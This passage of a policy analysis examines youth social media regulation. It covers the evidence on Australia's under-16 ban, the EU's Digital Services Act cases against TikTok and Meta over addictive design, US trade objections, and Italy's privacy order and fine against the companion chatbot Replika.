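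Other large studies are less favourable to the law. A team at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use of social media or games led to more anxiety or depression a year later. In January 2026 Ben Singh and colleagues published a study of about 100,000 Australian pupils in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Moderate users generally had the best well-being. The heaviest users did worse, but so did older teenagers, especially boys, who used no social media at all. Lonely teenagers may have less reason to use it, so the study cannot show that abstaining was harmful. It does suggest that an age limit should aim to reduce heavy use rather than abolish accounts.

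Experiments are better at identifying causes, but few have involved under-16s. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) recruited about 35,000 American adults who used Facebook or Instagram and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The emotional state of this group improved by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users, compared with people who deactivated for only a week. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile.

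The law could still be worthwhile if the average effects are small, because averages can conceal serious harm to a minority, such as a girl whom strangers blackmail over intimate pictures, and a small gain for each of two million children would add up. Haidt also argues that studies of individuals miss a collective harm. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the experiment measures the harm of isolation along with the benefit of leaving. If the whole class left together, nobody would be isolated from classmates. This is the best argument for a legal age limit, and researchers can test it in Australia if most children actually leave.

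The evidence for setting the limit at 16 is weaker. A British study by Amy Orben and colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. The first two age ranges fit Australia's limit quite well, but the third is above it.

### Five million accounts and 200,000 children

In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts, and by June the total had passed 5 million. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the count must include second accounts, dormant accounts and probably some that belonged to adults.

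eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, in November and December 2025, just before or around the time the law began. It surveyed 1,021 of the families again in March and April 2026, and reports results for the 803 children who were still under 16. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

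| Children aged 10 to 15 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
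| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

All these changes except Instagram's were statistically significant. A 10.3-point fall among two million children means only about 200,000 fewer had an account, although 5 million accounts were removed. The largest fall was on YouTube, which anyone can watch without logging in. Snapchat was the only restricted platform that significantly fewer children used, and it is hard to use without an account.

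The survey has no comparison group because the law applied to the whole country at once. Children may also have been less willing to admit having an account once platforms were not supposed to allow it, and a survey near the end of the school year may record different habits from one in autumn. These weaknesses make the fall in accounts uncertain, but they are unlikely to hide a large fall in use.

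The children who kept accounts rarely needed a workaround. Among them, 50.2 per cent said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1 per cent had listed themselves as 16 or older. Fewer used VPNs, which Albanians needed to reach TikTok. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers who had helped to design Australia's age-check system opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16, and that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. A platform could still detect a child later from the child's behaviour, so the test shows that the entry check is weak but not necessarily that the whole system is.

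A child who lies about their age may be worse off than before the ban. According to eSafety, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned before the law began that a 14-year-old who enters a false date of birth can end up with an adult account that lacks the safety features for teenagers. Before December 2025, the same child could have held a teenage account openly. The rise in parents unaware of their children's use, which occurred only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, points to the same problem.

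### Little sign of better health so far

Children turned to other services within three months. Besides the rise in Pinterest use, the share of children using the photo app BeReal rose from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent, and children reported using messaging services and online games more often. Use of Reddit and Kick also rose, although the law covers both. The number of children in the sample using Kick went from about two to about nine. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported that AI chatbot use did not change significantly.

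Most children told eSafety that little or nothing had changed in their offline activities, problems with Internet use or well-being, and 65.4 per cent said the law had not affected them. Family conflict over technology stayed the same. Where average scores changed, the effects were small, at 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations.

Social norms changed more. The proportion of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74 per cent, and the proportion who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed (17.3 per cent, down from 22.6). If Haidt's argument is right, these changes should come first. They may last if enforcement improves, or fade once children notice that their friends are still on social media.

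A team at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months later, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal*. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 per cent of adolescents said that they had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 per cent said that they had used someone else's. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16.

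The law does not cover over-16s, so they are a rough comparison group, like the one Wang used to study China's gaming limits. If 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have followed the same trend as the older group, the law held their use down somewhat. But the groups are small, and older teenagers may increase their use for reasons that don't apply to younger ones.

The market research firm Pureprofile put continued use among under-16s at 78 per cent, and found that only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan. Close to half of those said they could pass as older than 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). This is a company's own survey and deserves less weight than the other two, but its results are consistent with theirs. The platforms urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on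 early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026).

eSafety argues that nobody can yet judge the policy's effect on health, because the platforms have not created the conditions for one. That is fair, although a health measure that works only with the full cooperation of companies that oppose it has a design problem. The regulator did do something that the Albanian and Pakistani governments never did, which was to question children before the restriction as well as after it. It collected a six-month round in June and July 2026, and the twelve-month round is due to finish in December. The evaluation will run for two years and will also use phone-tracking data and administrative records. Its plan is on a public register, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient results.

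The government has meanwhile turned to enforcement. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. A ruling against any of them would show for the first time what counts as a reasonable step.

### The High Court challenge

Australia's constitution has no bill of rights, but the High Court has found in it an implied freedom of political communication, which limits the laws parliament can make. A law that burdens this freedom has to pass a version of the proportionality test. The challenger has to point to an obvious and compelling alternative that would work as well while burdening the freedom less.

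The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and Reddit argued their challenges to the ban on 3 and 4 November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project had brought its case with two 15-year-olds but removed them because they might have become liable for legal costs. Reddit also argues that the law should not cover it because its users do not rely on networks of friends.

Reddit's barrister, Perry Herzfeld, accepted the aim of reducing harm but called the law "inept". He said that it left out gaming sites where children bully one another, required no specific measure to keep minors out and let anyone read most material without an account. He told the judges that if the government was worried about particular features, it should "regulate the features", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

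The government's lawyers answered that children's brains are still developing, so addictive features affect them more. Stephen Lloyd called the burden "indirect and modest", since children can still view some content without an account, and said the law favours no political viewpoint. He also claimed that the law has proven positive effects, which is hard to reconcile with eSafety's own finding of little change in well-being.

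Lloyd's argument about viewing without an account has a drawback for the government. The more children can still see, the less the law restricts their freedom, but it also protects them less from an endless feed. The judges may accept this, because a law need not solve the whole problem to be suitable. The court has not yet ruled, and its decision will be final.

### American objections

The US government has aimed most of its recent criticism at a newer Australian draft law, introduced in September 2026, that would have made platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds. The White House warned Australia about the draft and grouped its fines with digital services taxes, a long-standing American trade grievance (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). American officials also spoke of censorship and the effect on American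 companies (AAP, 2026, *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the aim was to give individuals control over what they see, not to give the government more power (Jose, 2026, *US warns Australia's social media algorithm reforms risk 'facilitating censorship'*).

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. It requires companies to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens, and the Greens secured fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected to "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The burden falls mostly on American companies because they lack Australian rivals, but the charge of censorship deserves more attention, since officials will have to decide which lawful material is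 seriously harmful. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

The government barred children from accounts first and turned to the design of feeds a year later, which is awkward because a court applying a necessity test would have preferred the reverse order. The government can reply that a feed setting users are free to ignore would do little for a 12-year-old.

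### Britain, Indonesia and Malaysia

Other countries acted without waiting for the Australian results. The British government announced an age limit in June 2026, the same month the *British Medical Journal* published its study. It had consulted the public on a limit and on milder options, such as restricting infinite scrolling. Britain starts with stronger enforcement powers than Australia had, because its Online Safety Act already lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and since July 2025 has required effective age checks for pornography and material about suicide and self-harm.

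In Bradford, England, researchers are running an experiment that Australia no longer can, randomly assigning groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 to an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night. Testing whole year groups lets them see what happens when friends cut back together, which is the situation Haidt's argument is about. The British government announced its limit before the trial had produced its main results.

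Indonesia's rules follow the health argument more closely than Australia's do. A 2025 regulation requires companies to assess the risks their services pose to children, including addiction, harm to psychological health, contact with strangers and pornography. Younger children may use only low-risk services, and 16- and 17-year-olds need a parent's consent for high-risk ones. In March 2026 the government began removing under-16s from eight high-risk platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and the game platform Roblox. Australia's ban does not cover Roblox, so a child there can still switch to it from Instagram. Indonesia can also cut off companies that refuse to comply, which raises the same problems as Pakistan's blocks.

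In November 2025, Malaysia approved an under-16 limit for social media, to be introduced in 2026. It already required social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users in the country to obtain a licence. Few local companies could reach that threshold. Smaller apps with the same kind of feed may not need a licence, whether they are Malaysian or foreign.

Malaysia differs from Australia mainly in how it plans to check ages, which is through official documents such as identity cards and passports. These checks would probably catch more children than an estimate from a selfie. But every adult may have to prove their age too, in a country that prosecutes people for offensive posts. Australia's rule that identity papers cannot be the only option lets in more 15-year-olds but protects more adults.

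### Chatbots under separate codes

Australia's limit on accounts does not apply to AI companions, since a chatbot does not connect its users with one another. The online safety regulator, eSafety, instead covers them through industry codes, which trade associations draft and eSafety registers and enforces. The codes that cover companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. They require companies to keep minors from sexual material and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to check users' ages where a chatbot can produce such material. The codes apply equally to Australian and foreign products, and companies that breach them can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

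The age limit restricts accounts, while the codes restrict content. A 14-year-old may not have an Instagram account, however harmless the posts, but may talk to a companion chatbot as long as the conversation avoids the listed subjects. Inman Grant had said schools were reporting that children of 10 and 11 spent five or six hours a day with AI companions. The codes do not limit that time if the conversations are merely affectionate.

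The Digital Duty of Care Act may close part of this gap, because it sets minimum safety standards for chatbots and games as well as social platforms. Its effect on constant availability and flattery will depend on whether the regulator and the courts count emotional dependence as a foreseeable harm.

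## The European Union's case against TikTok's design

Unlike Australia, the European Union began with the design of feeds. Since 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has pressed TikTok and Meta to change the features that keep people watching, without blocking their apps. The law it uses covers large platforms of any nationality. Changing those features fits the health argument better than blocking an app does. But by early December 2026 the Commission had not taken a final decision on TikTok's feed, and the US government was treating the EU's platform rules as an attack on American companies.

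### How the Digital Services Act reaches design

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population), to look for dangers in their own services and reduce them. It does not ban infinite scrolling or autoplay.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri note in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) that the law's preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural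 addictions. No clinical diagnosis of social media addiction exists, but they argue that the law can protect users' control over their own time without one.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and can demand internal documents. It may then set out its case in preliminary findings, after which the company can read the file and reply. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Otherwise the Commission can issue a decision and a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to 186 billion dollars in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would put the maximum fine at about 11 billion dollars.

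The DSA also allows a temporary block on a whole platform, but only a judge can order one. The breach must be continuing and causing serious harm, and must involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Albania's ministers blocked TikTok for a year without having to meet any of these conditions.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission's first success came quickly, against a reward scheme that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024 through TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app. The scheme paid adults for behaviour that TikTok's recommender system is designed to maximise. They collected points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchanged them for gift vouchers or TikTok's virtual coins.

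The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before the launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the scheme, citing a danger to mental health, especially that of children, who might get past the age check. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, publicly asked whether "lite" social media was as addictive as "light" cigarettes. Two days later TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU. In August it promised to withdraw the scheme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the promise. The Commission made the promise binding and closed the case 105 days after opening it.

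TikTok gave up little, because the scheme was a few weeks old and ran in only two EU countries. No court considered whether the rewards were addictive, and the Commission never showed that French or Spanish users watched less after the rewards ended. The episode mainly established that a company could face suspension for launching a feature before studying its risks. Infinite scroll and personalised recommendation are much harder for TikTok to give up because the whole app depends on them.

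### The findings of February 2026

The Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it announced preliminary findings against four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its own data, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

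The Commission considered TikTok's existing safeguards inadequate because users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. TikTok's internal figures on its one-hour reminder, which surfaced in Kentucky's lawsuit, support the criticism of the time-management tools.

The Commission said TikTok needed to change "the basic design of its service" but set no deadline. Its examples were disabling, over time, key features such as infinite scroll; introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night; and adapting the recommender system.

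The Commission's findings are provisional, though some journalists called them an order, including Tual (2026) in *Come TikTok è diventato il peggior nemico delle autorità*, a Le Monde article translated by an Italian magazine. The Commission describes its view as one held "at this stage" and says the findings "do not prejudge the outcome of the investigation". TikTok therefore has no legal duty yet to change anything. It called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means.

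### Rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the Commission extended its case to the order in which TikTok shows videos. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes this as harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One video about a day's meals is harmless, but the officials thought that hundreds could harm a girl worried about her weight.

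TikTok tries to break up such sequences with what it calls dispersion, but the Commission found this ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

TikTok's own risk report gives outsiders little reason to trust the safeguards. It rated the combined risk from prolonged use, repeated content and social comparison as medium-high before safeguards and medium after. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the lower rating drew on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so a count of removals cannot show whether someone is still getting a fifth sad video in a row.

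The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch. In the ranking formula that leaked in 2021, this would mean giving less weight to playing time. Montana, Congress and Albania made no similar request. Because the change would affect ranking and leave every video online, the risk of censorship is smaller than in Pakistan, where the regulator counted deleted links. But someone who makes honest videos about depression could still lose viewers if TikTok decides that the whole subject is dangerous in large amounts. A rule about watching time carries less of this risk than a list of unhealthy subjects.

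TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). They were the third set of findings against the company in a year, after a set in July on the protection of minors' accounts, and all three were still preliminary in early December.

### Do these features weaken self-control?

The Commission cites "scientific research" for its claim about self-control but doesn't name the studies in its announcement. One relevant study is *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. Software that participants installed recorded an average of about two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers combined.

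The economists offered one randomly chosen group 2.50 dollars for every hour by which they cut this use over twenty days. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that current use builds a habit that raises later use. The economists gave another group a tool for setting their own daily limits, without payment, and that group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

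The result from the limit tool matters more for the Commission. People who watch as much as they want have no use for a limit, so the fall in use suggests that many people watch more than they would choose in advance. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists attributed 31 per cent of use to self-control problems. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it comes from volunteers studied in the first months of the pandemic. It also cannot show which feature is responsible, because participants used the apps with all their usual features.

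Later experiments have changed one feature at a time:

- **Personalised ranking.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta to give thousands of consenting users a chronological feed for three months in 2020. Compared with users who kept the normal feed, they spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. The Instagram group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.
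- **Autoplay.** In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American Netflix users. Switching off autoplay shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing.
- **Notifications.** Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, found in a two-week trial with 237 people that those who received notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control. People who received none felt more anxious. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2024), Dekker and colleagues found that a week without notifications did not reduce the time people spent on their phones.

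The case against infinite scroll has less direct evidence. Baranowska and Malgieri cite several studies in which short videos or endless feeds left people with gaps in memory and a poorer sense of how much time had passed. In a laboratory experiment with 60 people, *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (2023), Chiossi and colleagues found that a short break on TikTok made people worse at remembering a task they had meant to do, while a break on Twitter or YouTube did not. TikTok differs from the other two in many ways, so the experiment cannot show whether scrolling caused the effect.

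A fall in viewing time is ambiguous, since people may leave a chronological feed simply because it is duller. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's result makes a self-control explanation more plausible, but the two kinds of evidence come from different people and apps. None of these experiments tested minors on TikTok. The Commission says it has TikTok's internal data and documents, which may fill the gap, but it has not published them. TikTok could settle much of the question by randomly switching off infinite scroll for some users and comparing how long they and other users watch at night.

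### Whether the law is clear enough

Some lawyers who share the Commission's concern doubt the legal basis of its case. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that a company could not have inferred from a duty to reduce systemic risks that it had to switch off autoplay by default. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design under Article 35, after public consultation, as it did on protecting minors, but it did not. Morgan suspects that it prefers to negotiate. Preliminary findings put immediate pressure on a company, whereas the Commission took about seventeen months to move from preliminary findings against X to its first DSA fine. At that pace, a decision on TikTok would come in mid-2027, with years of appeals to follow.

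Albania's ban failed in court partly because its legal basis was too vague, but the Commission is in a better position. Parliament and the member states passed the DSA, which names recommender systems and mental well-being, and the Commission told TikTok in 2024 that it was investigating addictive design. The Commission is also asking for much less than a total block, so a court may accept a less precise legal basis. Morgan's objection is strongest against a fine for past conduct. It would be much weaker against a future duty to change the design, once the Commission had spelled out that duty.

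The Commission is also seeking clearer laws. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. However, the word "solely" would let a company add one survey question to its formula and leave watching time dominant. A planned Digital Fairness Act may also require companies to give consumers effective controls to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Isola. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the TikTok case but wants binding rules, because many leading platforms share the same design.

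### Does the Commission treat TikTok's rivals the same way?

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over the same four features on Instagram and Facebook. It again cited "autopilot mode", the company's disregard of night-time use, and time limits that users can easily dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It asked Meta to turn infinite scroll and autoplay off by default, introduce screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system less engagement-oriented. These demands are, if anything, more specific than those on TikTok.

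| Preliminary findings, 2026 | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised recommendation |
| 29 April | Meta | Age checks for children under 13 |
| 10 July | Meta | The same four features as in TikTok's February findings |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |

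The Commission acted against TikTok first on both addictive design and rabbit holes, though it opened its Meta investigation only three months after TikTok's and was still examining rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook in July. Officials admitted in November that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok. The Commission has also investigated addictive design at the Chinese-founded shopping platforms Temu and Shein, which use games and rewards to bring customers back.

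The threshold of 45 million users is the part of the DSA most likely to favour European companies, but it does not exempt an obvious European rival to TikTok. Zalando, a German clothes shop, and Booking.com, a Dutch travel site, are both above it, and Zalando challenged its inclusion in court and lost. No European company runs a video feed of comparable size. Baranowska and Malgieri note that smaller services with the same design tricks, such as dating apps, escape the DSA's risk duties. Some of these services are European. Netflix, an American company, also escapes these duties because it chooses its own catalogue and does not host what users post, so the DSA does not protect a teenager who stays up because the next episode starts automatically.

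### The French inquiry into TikTok alone

In 2025 France's National Assembly set up a committee of inquiry that covered only TikTok and its psychological effects on minors, after several families had accused the company of driving their children to suicide. On 12 June the committee questioned TikTok's representatives for about three hours. Its report in September recommended barring under-15s from social media and imposing a night-time curfew on older teenagers' use. TikTok said the committee was making it a scapegoat for problems across the industry and society.

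The rapporteur, Laure Miller, a member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, told Tual that the committee had left out the other platforms because TikTok seemed to them to epitomise the worst of social media and its lack of openness hurt its reputation. Many of her colleagues had wanted to include other companies, and she had assured them that the recommendations would apply to all. When asked, she agreed that publicity had also played a part, because the inquiry needed "a clearly visible target" to reach young people.

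This is a reasonable way to get teenagers' attention, and Miller kept her word about the recommendations. In January 2026 the National Assembly approved her bill to keep under-15s off social media in general. But an inquiry into one company cannot show that it is worse than its rivals. Albania's government made the same mistake with its count of reports about TikTok. The choice of TikTok also had a political context. The French researcher Olivier Ertzscheid told Tual that a successful Chinese app is an anomaly in a market of almost exclusively American platforms and has attracted geopolitical interests. If a legislature investigates only the Chinese company, that company can plausibly reply that its nationality drew the attention.

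### The American charge of protectionism

The US government makes the opposite complaint, that Europe singles out American companies. In February 2025 President Trump directed his officials to look into foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology firms. That August he threatened "substantial" extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or platform laws. He said these measures gave China's largest technology companies a complete pass. A Commission spokesman answered that its three latest DSA decisions had concerned TikTok, AliExpress and Temu, all Chinese-owned, and that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory.

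The dispute escalated after 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined X 120 million euros for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and refusing data to researchers. None of these violations concerned compulsive use. Eleven days later, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Spotify, SAP and Siemens, among others. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Breton, who had led the action against TikTok Lite. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would respond to unjustified measures if necessary, and Macron called the bans intimidation.

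In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on goods from EU countries planning digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 21 July American lawmakers urged him to open a trade investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 lets the United States impose tariffs when it decides that a foreign practice burdens American commerce, even if it has not won a case at the WTO.

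Two days later the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers. The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the EU's budget (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

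The American complaint groups together laws that deserve different answers. The Digital Markets Act is easier to criticise as a disguised restriction on trade, because most of the companies it covers are American and it aims to open their markets to competitors, some of which are European. The Commission can answer that the law also covers ByteDance and Booking.com. The DSA's design cases are harder to criticise on these grounds. The Commission brought the first one against a Chinese company and then made nearly the same demands of an American one, and no European video app is likely to gain Instagram's audience if Instagram becomes less absorbing. American state attorneys general are also suing Meta and TikTok over the same features.

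The objection about speech has more substance for the DSA's rules on illegal content and disinformation, where officials can end up judging what people say, than for its rules on design. Autoplay expresses no viewpoint, so the Commission would be easier to defend abroad if it kept its design cases strictly separate from its disputes over content. Tariff threats still affect the design cases, because a tariff on European cars or wine would cost far more than the Commission could gain from changing one feature of one app. By leaving its findings preliminary, the Commission can still settle with Meta or TikTok for modest commitments.

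## Italy's order against the companion app Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its companion chatbot, Replika. Because Replika cannot answer a message without processing it, this single order amounted to a ban, whereas the European Commission took two years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's design. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros. It had acted out of concern for children and emotionally fragile people, but it found only breaches of privacy law and never examined whether people become dependent on the app.

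### The order of February 2023

Replika lets users create a "virtual friend", choose whether it is a friend, romantic partner or mentor, and talk to it by text or voice. Its developer, Luka, advertised it as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and look for love. Subscribers could also pay for sexual conversations. In late 2022 some users complained that even the free version made unwanted sexual remarks, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*.

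Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites journalists' tests that found the app gave children unsuitable replies, and app store reviews that complained of sexual content. The Garante's own checks showed that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app carried on even when users said they were under age. The Garante also argued that an app designed to act on people's moods could increase the risks to fragile users. It cited no study of that risk and gave no estimate of how many Italian children used Replika.

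Italy had no law on AI companions at the time, but the Garante, a privacy regulator, could act on these worries under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR applied to Luka because the company offered its app to people in Italy. It requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, such as needing the data to carry out a contract. Under Italian law, minors cannot make a valid contract for a service that takes so much of their data, so the Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with its under-age users. Luka's privacy notice did not make any other ground clear.

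The order covered adults too, because Luka could not tell them apart from children. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed it alone under an emergency procedure that requires the other board members to approve the decision within thirty days. When he used the same procedure against ChatGPT eight weeks later, Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain its urgency, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list. The Replika order gave few details about its urgency either, although a chatbot sending sexual messages to children is a more obvious emergency than a poor privacy notice.

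### Six conditions for reopening

Luka blocked Replika in Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended it on six conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to:

- show users an updated privacy notice before they registered
- add an age check to every registration page
- stop minors whom it had turned away from trying again with another date of birth
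- let users easily see, correct and delete their data
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing the language of their messages
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

Albania's government never showed that it had tried milder measures like these before blocking TikTok. But none of them limits the time people spend with Replika or protects fragile adults, whom the Garante had named as a group at risk in February. When the order came out, the consultant Robert Grosvenor said that age checks would not address other harms, according to Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. He meant bias and discrimination, but age checks do not address dependence either.

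Luka went further on sexual content than the conditions required. It promised to end sexual conversations in Italy and to offer a free version and a paid one with "romantic" content, arguing that card payment would act as an extra age check. Romantic conversations may create as strong an attachment as sexual ones, so the change did more to protect children from explicit messages than to protect users from dependence.

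In 2025 the Garante found the age checks easy to get around. Children who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in their profile and keep their access. Users could avoid the 24-hour bar on trying again by opening a private browsing window and giving a different email address. The app questioned users' ages only when they stated unambiguously that they were under 18.

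### What the fine covered and what it left open

In its decision of April 2025, the Garante judged Luka's conduct as of 2 February 2023. It found that Luka had not identified the legal ground for each use of people's data, including the use of conversations to develop its language model. The privacy notice was incomplete, partly misleading and available only in English. Luka said the app was for adults but did not check users' ages. A company that serves only adults does not need children's data, so the Garante treated the lack of checks as a breach of the rule against collecting more data than necessary. It considered this breach especially serious because the conversations were intimate, and mentioned foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

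The Garante announced the fine in *AI* (Garante Privacy, 2025). Luka had not answered the charges or asked for a hearing. It has since appealed, according to a note on the Garante's website.

The Garante dropped a charge that Luka had failed to obtain valid consent for the use of children's data, on the grounds that the company did not offer the service to minors. This seems inconsistent with the Garante's 2023 order, in which it noted that Luka's terms let people aged 13 to 17 use the app with a parent's permission.

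The Garante also never ruled on whether a company may use what people tell a companion app about their illnesses or sex lives, because the formal charges of 2024 omitted Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives special protection to information about health, sex life and beliefs. In 2023 the Garante had listed Article 9 among the articles that Luka was breaching, and Luka had replied that users volunteer such details and thereby consent to their use.

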